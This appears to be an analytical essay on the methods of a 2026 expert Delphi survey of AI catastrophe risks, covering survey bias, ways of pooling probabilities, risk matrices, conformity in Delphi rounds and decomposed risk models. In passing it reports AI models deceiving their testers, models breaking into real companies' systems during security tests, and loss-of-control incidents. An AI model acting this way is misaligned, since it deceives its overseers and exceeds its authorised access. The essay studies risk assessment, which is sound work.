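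The Delphi panel was not an audience that had turned up for a talk, but the same problem could affect it. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 completed the survey. Suppose those 163 gave some risk an average 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the other 663 would have said 5 per cent. The average for everyone invited would be:

(163 × 20 + 663 × 5) ÷ 826 = 8 per cent

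That would take the risk below the study's 10 per cent threshold. The 5 per cent figure is hypothetical, and the people who did not reply may just have been busy. But nobody knows what they think, so the study's confidence intervals cannot account for their views.

The other routes onto the panel probably added to the bias, because some panellists nominated themselves and the entry conditions favoured people who worked on AI risk professionally. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts. Panellists also chose which risks to rate, so the bias may be stronger for some risks than for others, which could change the ranking of risks as well as the overall level of the estimates. Comparing the answers of panellists who used the public form with those of invited panellists would partly test for this bias.

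Saeri and colleagues also concede that their panellists have no record of accurate forecasting and may be less well calibrated than people who do. In their defence, they argue that generalists could not tell 24 technical risks apart, and the later scoring of the persuasion tournament gives this some support. But they could easily have added a few dozen superforecasters as a comparison group, or some short-range questions that would by now have shown which panellists forecast well.

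The researchers describe the averages as summaries of belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". That is a fair description, but they do not always keep to it. They argue that many risk governance frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cite American dam safety guidelines, whose limits are meant for estimates of how often dams will actually fail. MIT's project page goes further, with a heading stating that 18 of the risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", which presents the panel's beliefs as measurements.

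### What the 10 per cent figure counts

A probability of disaster means little without a definition of the disaster, a deadline and any conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists estimates of the probability of human extinction that researchers gave this year. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put it above 10 per cent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought there was an even chance of such measures and that they would remove the danger entirely, his unconditional estimate would be 35 per cent.

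The Delphi study gave its panellists a deadline and a scale, so its answers are easier to compare than these. But the scale doesn't specify two things that could greatly affect the results.

#### One event or a five-year total?

The catastrophic level begins at $100 billion of financial loss, which could mean the loss from a single event or the sum of all losses between 2025 and 2030. The scale labels this level "economic collapse", which suggests a single event. But the team raised the threshold because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, which suggests accumulated losses, and at least one panellist read it that way.

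If the $100 billion threshold applies to a single event, that event would have to be ten times worse than NotPetya, a 2017 malware attack that was one of the most expensive cyberattacks on record and that the White House estimated to have cost about $10 billion. If the threshold applies to total losses over five years, $20 billion a year is enough. A panellist who expects AI-assisted fraud to cost a steady $25 billion a year should therefore put nearly all 100 points on "catastrophic" under the five-year reading and almost none under the single-event reading.

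A few such panellists can change an average. If nine out of ten read the threshold as a single event and give it a 2 per cent probability, and the tenth reads it as a total and gives it 100 per cent, the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8 per cent. That is above the probability threshold, although nine of the ten thought a catastrophe very unlikely. The problem should be worst for fraud, cybercrime and other harms that add up steadily, and smallest for risks that people associate with mass deaths.

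#### Compared with what?

In June 2026, Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the study on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. Vasco Grilo replied by asking how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, he suggested, perhaps AI had "simply" become associated with the risks because people are building it into almost everything, and had not increased them.

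Suppose fraud would cost the world $90 billion over five years without AI and $120 billion with it, and that criminals use AI in nearly every scam by 2030. A panellist who counts all fraud involving AI would call this a catastrophe, but one who counts only the extra losses would get $30 billion, well short of the threshold. The study's two scenarios don't resolve this difference, because AI is present in both and they differ only in how hard people try to reduce the risks.

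The definitions that panellists saw partly address the objection. They describe fraud committed "using AI systems", for example, so a scam without AI should not count. Some risks also have a baseline of zero. Misaligned AI, which the panel gave a 17 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, cannot exist in a world without AI. But false information, inequality and the concentration of power are much older than AI. If panellists included harm that would have happened anyway, the study overstates these risks relative to misalignment, so its ranking could be wrong as well as its numbers. Researchers could test Grilo's question with a simple experiment in which half the panel estimates the same harms from all causes.

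#### The comparison with Metaculus

Saeri and colleagues reply to doubts about calibration by comparing their results with other forecasts. They say the panel's judgements are broadly consistent, "within an order of magnitude", with those on forecasting platforms, and cite a question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. They add that the persuasion tournament's estimates for 2030 were much lower because its definition of catastrophe was much stricter. The three sets of questions are very different:

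| | 2026 Delphi study | Metaculus | Persuasion tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | Deaths of about 800 million people |
| Role of AI | Any, including misuse by people | A malfunction | Any |
| Deadline | September 2030 | End of 2031 | 2030 |
| Probability | At least 10% for each of 18 risks | 25%, later 40% | 0.01% to 0.35% |

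The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* had a community forecast of 25 per cent, from only 37 forecasters. Its threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than the Delphi study's, which makes the event more likely. But as *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains, the rules exclude disasters that people order an AI system to cause or that result from human negligence. This leaves out most of what the Delphi panel considered under weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

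"Within an order of magnitude" is also a very easy test. Any figure from 2.5 to 100 per cent is within a factor of ten of 25 per cent, so a panel could have put a risk's chance of catastrophe at either 3 or 90 per cent and passed. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence that the panel was right.

The point about the tournament is stronger, since far more events could kill 1 million people than 800 million. The difference in definition could therefore explain much of the gap between 0.35 per cent and the panel's figures. Nobody can say how much, because the tournament did not ask its specialists about the Delphi study's thresholds.

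### How quickly the estimates age

The Delphi panellists gave their final answers in November 2025. By December 2026, 15 of the 60 months those answers covered had passed. If the risk of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was spread evenly over the 60 months, and no such catastrophe had occurred, the original estimate of 21.5 per cent should fall to about 17 per cent for the remaining 45 months. But most panellists probably expected the danger to grow as AI improved, in which case the estimate should fall less.

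The age of the Delphi panel's ratings of misalignment and dangerous capabilities matters less than the news the panel did not have. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Martin wrote in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* in September that a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers had moved the risk of self-improving AI to the centre of public debate.

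Even surveys from 2026 are already out of date. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, began surveying people with US national security experience on 30 April, according to its *AI and the Future of National Security*. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led that survey and co-authored the Delphi study, says in the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that the loss-of-control incidents happened after the survey closed, and "I'm sure they would have influenced the results". Many respondents had already revised their predictions in the preceding months.

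Forecasts on Metaculus can change every day, and the community's probability of a disaster from an AI malfunction had risen from 25 to 40 per cent by about October 2025. There were so few forecasters that a handful of new ones could have caused much of that rise. A new Delphi round would probably also give higher figures for loss of control, but those figures would not necessarily be more accurate, because vivid recent incidents can cause availability bias.

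### When not to ask experts

Granger Morgan, who helped develop Carnegie Mellon's method for ranking risks, set out the limits of elicitation in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014). He had used the technique for decades and thought it valuable, but warned that people treat it as an inexpensive substitute for research. Overconfidence was one of his main concerns. In many of the studies he reviewed, far more than 2 per cent of true values fell outside ranges that people had been 98 per cent sure of. Physicists have made the same mistake in their own field, and for many years published error ranges for the speed of light that were too narrow.

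Morgan held that analysts should turn to elicitation when a decision cannot wait for better evidence, and only if some people know enough to make informed predictions. On some questions nobody knows enough, even if many well-qualified researchers work on the subject. An expert on AI deception may know in detail how today's models mislead their testers but be no better than anyone else at predicting whether a future model will kill a million people.

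By this standard, experts have a better basis for estimating some of the 24 risks than others. Specialists in fraud and cybercrime can base their estimates on past losses, although more research into those losses might be more useful than another survey. For misalignment and extreme concentration of power, the case for asking experts now is that governments must act before better evidence arrives, but it is doubtful that anyone has the predictive knowledge Morgan required. Experts can still explain how such a disaster might happen, which warning signs to look for and why they disagree, but their knowledge may not support a probability as precise as 17 or 18 per cent.

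## What happens when many judgements are combined into one ranking?

To rank risks from a panel's answers, the organisers have to combine many people's answers about each risk into a single figure, then compare the figures. Both steps involve choices, and a different choice can change the ranking even if every expert's answer stays the same.

### Pooling five probabilities

Suppose five experts put the chance of some AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1, 2, 5, 20 and 60 per cent. The simplest way to pool their answers is to take the mean, which statisticians call a linear pool:

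(1 + 2 + 5 + 20 + 60) ÷ 5 = 17.6 per cent

The expert who said 60 per cent accounts for 12 of those 17.6 points. The median is 5 per cent, and it would still be 5 per cent if that expert had said 99.

Another common method is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are p ÷ (1 − p), so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25. The analyst multiplies the five experts' odds, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

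Fifth root of (0.0101 × 0.0204 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1.5) ≈ 0.0835

0.0835 ÷ 1.0835 ≈ 7.7 per cent

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as taking an ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds. On that scale, the step from 1 per cent down to 0.01 per cent is about as large as the step from 50 per cent up to 99, so very low answers have a strong effect. If the most optimistic expert had said one in a million instead of 1 per cent, the geometric mean of odds would have fallen from 7.7 to 1.3 per cent, and the ordinary mean only from 17.6 to 17.4. A single answer of exactly zero would make the pooled probability zero.

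The choice of average matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. If the threshold is 10 per cent, as in the 2026 Delphi study, the mean for this catastrophe is above it, while the median and the geometric mean of odds are below it. The study's figures are means, so a minority of very worried panellists could have pushed some of the 18 risks above 10 per cent. Gaps this large occur in practice, as in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where the mean probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was more than three times the median. The Delphi data are public, so anyone can work out how many risks would pass the threshold if medians were used instead.

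### Which rule suits which purpose

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the conditions under which each rule produces exactly the right answer. The mean is right when one expert has the correct picture and nobody knows which one. It therefore suits a government calculating expected losses with no reason to trust one expert over another. The geometric mean of odds is right when, for example, every expert is reporting on the same evidence.

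If each expert has seen different evidence, averaging their estimates is a mistake, because separate evidence should add up. Two doctors who each suspect a disease because of a different test should be more confident together than either was alone. Tammet and colleagues show that one should then multiply the experts' odds and correct the result so that the prior, the probability they all started from, is counted only once.

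The answer then depends heavily on the prior. Applied to the five experts above, their formula gives a combined probability of about four in a million if all five started at 50 per cent, and about 35 per cent if all five started at 5 per cent. In the first case, four of the experts must have found evidence against a catastrophe, some of it strong. In the second, two must have found evidence against it, two evidence for it and one nothing either way. Surveys of AI risk do not ask experts what they believed before they saw their evidence, so nobody can apply the formula to the results.

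Extremising is a rougher way to allow for separate evidence. The analyst pools the odds and raises them to a power greater than 1, which moves the result away from 50 per cent. The reasoning is that each expert lacks what the others know, so gives a more cautious answer than the group should. Squaring the five experts' pooled odds lowers the estimate from 7.7 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

Extremising, or pushing a combined forecast away from 50 per cent, has improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows mathematically that if experts hold different information, a small push is more likely to improve the forecast than to worsen it. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites earlier research finding that the plain mean tends to be too close to 50 per cent, but also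 examines when an analyst should move the forecast towards 50 per cent instead. Tournament organisers can tune the exponent that sets the size of the push on hundreds of questions with known answers. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, and experts who read the same papers and attend the same conferences may have little separate evidence. It would therefore be reckless to cut a risk estimate to a tenth of its size using a guessed exponent.

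#### Weights based on performance

Cooke's classical model uses a weighted mean. The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by their information score to get a weight, drops anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off, and scales the remaining weights so they add up to 1. Assuming equal weights, the pooled probability is 12.5 per cent if only the experts who said 5 and 20 per cent meet the cut-off, and 1.5 per cent if only those who said 1 and 2 per cent do.

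Testing whether such weights beat equal ones is circular if it uses the same seed questions that determined the weights. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke re-analysed 33 studies in 2017 to address this. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies on the original questions, and in 26 when they set the weights using 80 per cent of the questions and tested them on the rest. Their score rises with narrower ranges as well as better calibration. On the held-back questions, the advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges, and equal weights were somewhat better calibrated. An earlier check by Robert Clemen, in 2008, had found no clear advantage for performance weights.

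On balance, this evidence favours performance weights where good seed questions exist, though Cooke was testing his own method. It has little bearing on AI catastrophes, because the seed questions were about measurable quantities. The 2026 Delphi study had no seed questions and gave every rater of a risk the same weight, which *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) describes as the standard approach in a Delphi study of probabilities.

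The table sets out the rules, with p for a probability, o for odds and w for a weight:

| Rule | Formula | Result for the five experts | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) ÷ n | 17.6% | Expected losses, when any expert might be right |
| Median | Middle answer | 5% | Describing typical opinion |
| Geometric mean of odds | nth root of (o₁ × … × oₙ) | 7.7% | Different readings of the same evidence |
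| Extremising | Pooled odds raised to a power above 1 | 0.7% if squared | Separate evidence, with past results to set the power |
| Performance weights | w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ | 1.5% or 12.5% in the examples above | Fields with good seed questions |

### What no rule can do at once

It seems reasonable that the pooled probability of an outcome should not depend on how the organisers divide up the other outcomes, but with geometric pooling it can. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 60, 36 and 4 per cent, and another gives them 75, 5 and 20 per cent. The geometric pool is 75, 15 and 10 per cent. If the organisers merge the last two outcomes, the first expert's probabilities become 60 and 40 per cent, the second's become 75 and 25 per cent, and the pooled probability of the first outcome falls to 68 per cent. The arithmetic mean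 for that outcome is 67.5 per cent either way. Had the Delphi team used geometric pooling, merging "negligible" and "minor" harm into one level could have changed the pooled probability of catastrophe.

It also seems reasonable to ask that new evidence have the same effect whether it is taken into account before or after the experts' estimates are pooled. The arithmetic mean does not meet this requirement. Suppose two experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 20 and 60 per cent, and then a warning sign appears that is four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If an analyst averages the estimates first, the warning sign raises the average from 40 to 73 per cent. If the experts update first, their estimates rise to 50 and 86 per cent, which average 68. The geometric mean of odds gives 71 per cent in either order.

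In 1984 the statistician Christian Genest proved that this conflict is unavoidable. With three or more outcomes, and under mild technical conditions, a pooling rule can pass both tests only by adopting one expert's answers and ignoring everyone else's. Organisers therefore have to choose which test their rule can fail. The mean is a defensible choice for a survey that reports a spread over five levels of harm and will not be updated. The median would be awkward because the medians for the five levels may not add up to 100 per cent. For example, if three experts were each certain of a different level, the median for every level would be zero.

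Organisers who pool rankings instead of probabilities face another problem. Suppose one expert ranks fraud above weapons and weapons above misalignment. Another ranks weapons first, then misalignment, then fraud, and a colleague ranks misalignment first, then fraud, then weapons. Two of the three prefer fraud to weapons, two prefer weapons to misalignment, and two prefer misalignment to fraud, so majority voting produces a circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can do all of the following:

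- always produce a consistent order
- respect unanimous preferences
- make the order of any two options depend only on how people rank those two
- prevent one person from dictating the result.

The Delphi team avoided such circles by averaging numbers instead of rankings. But an order based on averages is only meaningful if each number means the same thing to different panellists and a difference of a given size means the same thing anywhere on the scale.

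### What an average severity hides

The study's main ranking uses mean severity, in which negligible harm counts as 1 and catastrophic harm as 5. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm and a risk with an equal chance of negligible or catastrophic harm both have a mean severity of 3, though only the second can cause a catastrophe.

Assigning dollar values to the severity levels shows how much the average leaves out. If a typical substantial loss is $10 million and a typical catastrophic one is $1 trillion, the certain risk has an expected loss of $10 million, while the gamble's is about $500 billion, or 50,000 times as much. Even a risk that is certain to do severe harm, with a mean severity of 4 and a typical loss of $1 billion, would have only 1/500 of the gamble's expected loss.

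This happens because the level numbers are evenly spaced and the harms are not. The minor, substantial and severe levels each cover a hundredfold range of financial losses. The even spacing is defensible because the catastrophic level has no upper limit, so a ranking by expected loss would depend almost entirely on how bad a worst case each panellist had in mind. But readers who see "expected severity" in a table may well mistake it for expected harm.

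The team also had to combine different kinds of harm within each answer. According to a page by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, panellists were to rate a risk that could do several kinds of harm at the highest level that applied. Under this rule, a risk that would do severe harm to health, property and privacy gets the same rating as one that would do severe harm to privacy alone.

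#### The trouble with risk matrices

Risk managers have met similar problems with risk matrices, which are grids with categories of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown as green, yellow or red. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks often end up in the same cell, and a smaller risk can get a higher priority than a larger one.

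Suppose a matrix counts any probability above 10 per cent as high and any loss above $1 billion as large. A risk with a 9 per cent chance of a $900 million loss has an expected loss of $81 million but falls in the lowest cell. It ranks below a risk with an 11 per cent chance of a $200 million loss, which has an expected loss of only $22 million. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats a case from Cox in which a matrix from a US military standard misorders two fuel-leak hazards in this way.

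Cox found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when likely hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, because they may lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many AI risks roughly fit that pattern. Biased hiring software is common, while an AI-designed pathogen would be rare but could do far more damage.

Even the way categories are numbered can change the ranking. A review of 30 papers on oil and gas, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, found that some users of risk matrices give the worst category the highest score and others give it the lowest. If 5 is the worst score on a five-point scale, a risk that scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact has a product of 10 and ranks below a risk that scores 3 and 4, whose product is 12. If 1 is the worst score instead, the products become 1 × 4 = 4 and 3 × 2 = 6, and the first risk ranks above the second because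 a lower product now means a worse risk.

The Delphi study is better than a matrix in some respects. Panellists spread their probability over all five levels instead of choosing one cell, and reversing the numbers would not change the order of the means, although changing the spacing between them would. If catastrophic harm counted as 10 instead of 5, each risk's score would rise by five times its probability of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities would come first with 4.57, followed by weapons and cyberattacks (4.54), power centralisation (4.37), competitive dynamics (4.32) and false information (4.08). Competitive dynamics would drop from joint first to fourth of these five, and the gap between the top and the bottom would grow from 0.05 points to about half a point.

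One of the project's charts has some of the faults of a matrix. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* plots each risk's mean severity against the probability that it does at least substantial harm, and describes risks in the upper right as "requiring immediate attention". Both figures come from the same five probabilities, so they are not separate pieces of information. Of the two risks with a mean severity of 3, the one that is certain to do substantial harm would appear at 100 per cent likelihood and the gamble at 50 per cent. The first would therefore look more urgent, even though it cannot cause a catastrophe.

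### How firm is the 2026 order?

The five highest mean severities range from 3.44 to 3.49. If every panellist moved 5 of their 100 points up by one level, a risk's mean would rise by 0.05, which is the whole gap between first and fifth place. Only 71 people rated false information, so if three of them had rated it two levels higher, it would have moved from fifth place to first.

Saeri and colleagues name all five risks in their abstract but only four in their executive summary and conclusion. They leave out competitive dynamics, which tied for the highest mean, and keep false information, which had the lowest of the five.

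Ranking by the probability of catastrophe changes the list:

| Risk | Probability of catastrophe | Place by mean severity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | Joint 1st |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | Joint 1st |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 4th |
| Misalignment | About 17% | Below 5th |
| Environmental harm | About 17% | Below 5th |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | Joint 1st |
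| False information | 12.8% | 5th |

The figure for environmental harm should be treated with some caution because it comes from PPC Land, a trade news site that misreports the panel's top concern in the same article. Because of rounding, we cannot tell which of the three risks near 17 per cent comes first, but false information clearly drops out of the top five. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, the project's website ranks risks this way by default and offers mean severity as an alternative. Visitors to the site and readers of the paper may therefore form different ideas about what the experts fear most.

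For the five risks ranked most severe, the published confidence intervals for the probability of catastrophe all contain 17.5 per cent. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two risks are equal, though. The estimate for dangerous capabilities was 8.7 percentage points higher than the one for false information, and the margin of error on that difference is about 6.6 points, according to a rough calculation from the published intervals that assumes the two groups of raters were independent. The data therefore support placing dangerous capabilities above false information on this measure, but not above weapons, power centralisation or competitive dynamics.

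#### Different raters for different risks

These intervals do not account for each risk having its own set of raters. Suppose Carla, a pessimist, rates only misalignment and gives it a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, though she would have given cybercrime 30 per cent. David, an optimist, rates only cybercrime and gives it 10 per cent, but would have given misalignment 5 per cent. Both think cybercrime is the greater danger, yet misalignment ranks first in the panel's figures, by 20 per cent to 10.

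With dozens of raters for each risk, some of these differences cancel out, but not if pessimists tend to specialise in certain subjects. That is plausible, since people who fear a loss of control over AI often choose to study it. The public data would allow a better comparison. The average panellist rated about eight risks, so roughly 30 people should have rated both risks in an average pair. An analyst could compare two risks using only those people's answers, or fit a statistical model that estimates how pessimistic each panellist is in general.

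The question about top concerns avoids this problem, because everyone chose from the same 24 risks. But counting votes loses other information. If every panellist considered the same risk the fourth most worrying, it would get no votes. The difference between counting votes and averaging levels may partly explain why overreliance on AI ranked so much higher for concern than for severity.

Weapons and cyberattacks, along with dangerous capabilities, rank near the top on every measure, so their positions are much more secure than those of competitive dynamics or false information.

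### Why the probabilities do not add up

The panel did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 18 risks above the threshold would cause a catastrophe. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the figures into one, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

With 18 risks of exactly 10 per cent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 85 per cent if the risks are independent, but 10 per cent if the catastrophes always happen together. The catastrophes cannot all be mutually exclusive, because their probabilities add up to 180 per cent.

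A shared cause can bring the figure close to the lower end. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance of a reckless race to build more powerful AI. If the race happens, each of the 18 catastrophes has an even chance of following, independently of the others, and if it does not, none of them can happen. Each risk then has a 10 per cent probability, as before, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

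0.2 × (1 − 0.5¹⁸) ≈ 20 per cent

If the race caused all 18 risks, stopping it would remove them all, but if the risks were independent, each would need its own remedy. The 18 answers are compatible with both possibilities, so a government cannot use them to decide which policy is better.

Tammet and colleagues give a formula for the chance that at least one of two risks occurs when both require the same condition. If the risks have probabilities a and b, the condition has probability s, and the risks are otherwise independent, that chance is a + b − ab ÷ s. The panel gave dangerous capabilities a probability of 21.5 per cent and weapons and cyberattacks 21.0 per cent. If the two were fully independent (s = 1), the chance of at least one would be 38 per cent. If both required AI systems to become expert weapons designers, and that had a 50 per cent chance, it would be 33 per cent. If the condition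 had only a 25 per cent chance, it would be 24 per cent, slightly more than the 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities alone.

#### When two categories describe the same event

Two risks can share a cause and still be separate events, but an attack with an AI-designed pathogen is one catastrophe, even if panellists count it under two risks.

Saeri and colleagues are inconsistent about whether their categories overlap. Their supplement says that the 24 categories were designed to be "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive" because experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. A footnote in the main paper says that the repository's authors put each risk in the most relevant category "rather than treating them as mutually exclusive".

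The definitions support the footnote. The definition of misalignment mentions AI systems that use dangerous capabilities such as deception, and the definition of dangerous capabilities mentions harm from misaligned systems. Power centralisation includes "increased societal inequality", which the inequality and unemployment category also covers. A panellist who expected AI to make a few companies extremely rich and everyone else poorer could reasonably have rated both of these last two categories as catastrophic.

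Overlap between the risks makes the count of 18 hard to interpret. Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, told MIT Sloan that it was "incredibly worrisome" to see a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe "across so many areas". That breadth would be worrying if the 18 were separate dangers. But to the extent that they describe the same few disasters, the count mostly reflects how finely the list divides them. For example, merging misalignment with dangerous capabilities would reduce the count by one but leave the level of risk unchanged.

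A future survey could ask panellists directly for the chance of at least one AI catastrophe of any kind. It could also ask how likely one catastrophe would be if another had already happened. But 24 risks make 276 pairs, so the organisers would have to choose a few.

### Learning or conformity?

Delphi organisers expect answers to move closer together from round to round. This may happen because panellists learn from each other's evidence, in which case the final answers should be better than the first ones. It may also happen because panellists clear up a misunderstanding about the question, which Saeri and colleagues give as one purpose of the rounds. But panellists may also move towards the majority simply because it is the majority.

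Answers can also appear to converge when nobody has changed their mind. If the expert who said 60 per cent in the example above leaves after the first round and the other four repeat their answers, the mean falls from 17.6 to 7 per cent. In the 2026 study, 58 of the 272 panellists did not complete all three rounds, so a fair comparison of any two rounds would include only those who took part in both.

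Some researchers treat convergence as a success in itself. *Modelling consensus building in Delphi practices for participated transport planning* (2015) describes an experiment in which seven people compared transport options. Their opinions were closer after the second round, and the paper concludes that this confirms the effectiveness of the interaction. The result does show that the interaction produced agreement, but pressure to conform would also have done so. *BARD* (2020), which presents a system for group analysis, notes that most changes in Delphi studies come in the second round and that agreement tends to rise. It describes improving the answers as the more basic aim.

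Anonymity removes the pressure to defer to senior colleagues, but not the pressure to agree with the majority. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, a comparison of surveys and Delphi studies, warns that even anonymous panellists can drop legitimate objections when they see which way the majority leans, and that results from early rounds can anchor later judgements.

Experiments have shown that panellists can shift their ratings towards what they are told the group thinks. In 1970 Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant ran a Delphi study on the goals of a school of education. The panellists rated one goal below average, but Cyphert and Gant falsely told them that the group had rated it highly. In the next round, they rated it well above average. Other people's opinions may be a legitimate reason to reconsider a question of values like this one, but the group did not hold the opinion reported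 to the panellists.

In an experiment published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as Switzerland's population density and crime figures over several rounds. When the students could see each other's estimates, the estimates converged and the students became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. A survey team that found the same pattern among AI experts could easily mistake it for a gain in accuracy.

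Other experiments are more favourable to Delphi. In RAND's 1968 tests, anonymous feedback improved the students' estimates more often than not. In 1996, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared different kinds of feedback in a forecasting task. People who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less readily than those who saw only statistics, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. This suggests that organisers should pay more attention to what panellists see before revising their estimates than to whether they revise them.

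*The COMET Handbook* and *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* both warn that the type of feedback may affect the result. Some organisers show panellists every comment, while others show only comments from those who gave unusually high or low ratings. The 2026 study showed panellists the comments and histograms of the group's ratings, so they could learn from others' reasons but could also simply follow the majority.

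Panellists in the 2026 study still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe after three rounds, so conformity cannot have been overwhelming. But a smaller pull towards the middle may well have affected the averages, and the published results cannot show how large it was. In a future study, the team could show everyone the comments but only a randomly chosen half of the panel the histograms. Any systematic difference between the two halves' final answers would measure the effect of seeing the majority's view.

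## Can narrower questions or simulated experts improve the estimates?

A panellist estimating the chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks will cause a catastrophe by 2030 has to consider the number of attackers, their skill, their victims' defences and the damage all at once. Two panellists who answer 10 per cent may picture very different attacks, and a third who answers 30 per cent may disagree with them about only one of these factors. Risk modellers therefore split the question into smaller quantities, ask experts about each one, and calculate the overall estimate from their answers.

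Nuclear engineers have worked this way for decades. The first large-scale example was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). A reactor has known parts, so engineers can list most of the ways it might fail. Nobody can yet do the same for general-purpose AI systems, which people use in ways their developers never planned.

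### How uncertainty multiplies

Take an invented type of online fraud. The expected loss per year is the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the loss from each success:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 2,000 | × 2 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Loss per success | $200,000 | $300,000 | × 1.5 |
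| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $60 million | × 6 |

The total rises sixfold even though no factor more than doubles. A critic who thinks AI will leave the success rate at 5 per cent can accept the other numbers and get $30 million, and everyone can see which number she disputes.

Suppose that each of the three figures with AI could be half or double the best guess. The loss would then range from $7.5 million, if all three are at their lowest, to $480 million, or 64 times as much, if all three are at their highest.

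Those extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent. Monte Carlo simulation gives a more realistic range. A computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' range, multiplies the three, and repeats this thousands of times. If each half-to-double range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the truth, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90 per cent of the simulated losses fall between about $18 million and $199 million. The average of all the simulated losses is $78 million, above the $60 million from the best guesses, because doubling a factor raises the loss by more than halving it lowers it.

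If the errors always go together, the 90 per cent range widens to between $7.5 million and $480 million. The expected loss rises by 70 per cent, to about $133 million, even though the experts' answers about each factor haven't changed.

AI skills tend to improve together, so a system that is better than expected at one stage of an attack will probably be better than expected at the others too. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models still treat the factors as independent. One reason is that accounting for relationships between factors takes more work, since five factors have 10 pairs that might be related and ten have 45.

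### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a detailed version of this approach in December 2025. Murray and colleagues describe the method, which has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. Then split the probability of success into the stages an attack must pass through.
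3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, using records of past attacks where they exist.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to measure how capable an AI system is.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The third step removes an ambiguity in the 2026 Delphi study, whose panellists may have counted harm that would have happened without AI. Here the result is the increase over a baseline without AI. But good baselines may become harder to find as AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, because there will be fewer recent attacks that don't involve it.

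Specialists also reviewed the baseline figures. As a test, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer in a field with unusually good records.

Linking the estimates to benchmarks lets an analyst look up a new AI system's score and read off the estimated risk without reconvening the experts. However, benchmark tasks only loosely resemble crimes. The team found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, for example, so it used hacking tests instead. A benchmark also cannot distinguish between systems that solve all its tasks, even if one barely does so and another is far more capable.

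In the last step, the computer draws all the factors in each simulated case from the same expert's answers. If an expert is pessimistic about everything, that pessimism carries through to the total instead of being offset by a colleague's optimism. However, the errors within one expert's answers are still mostly independent.

### What the nine cyber models found

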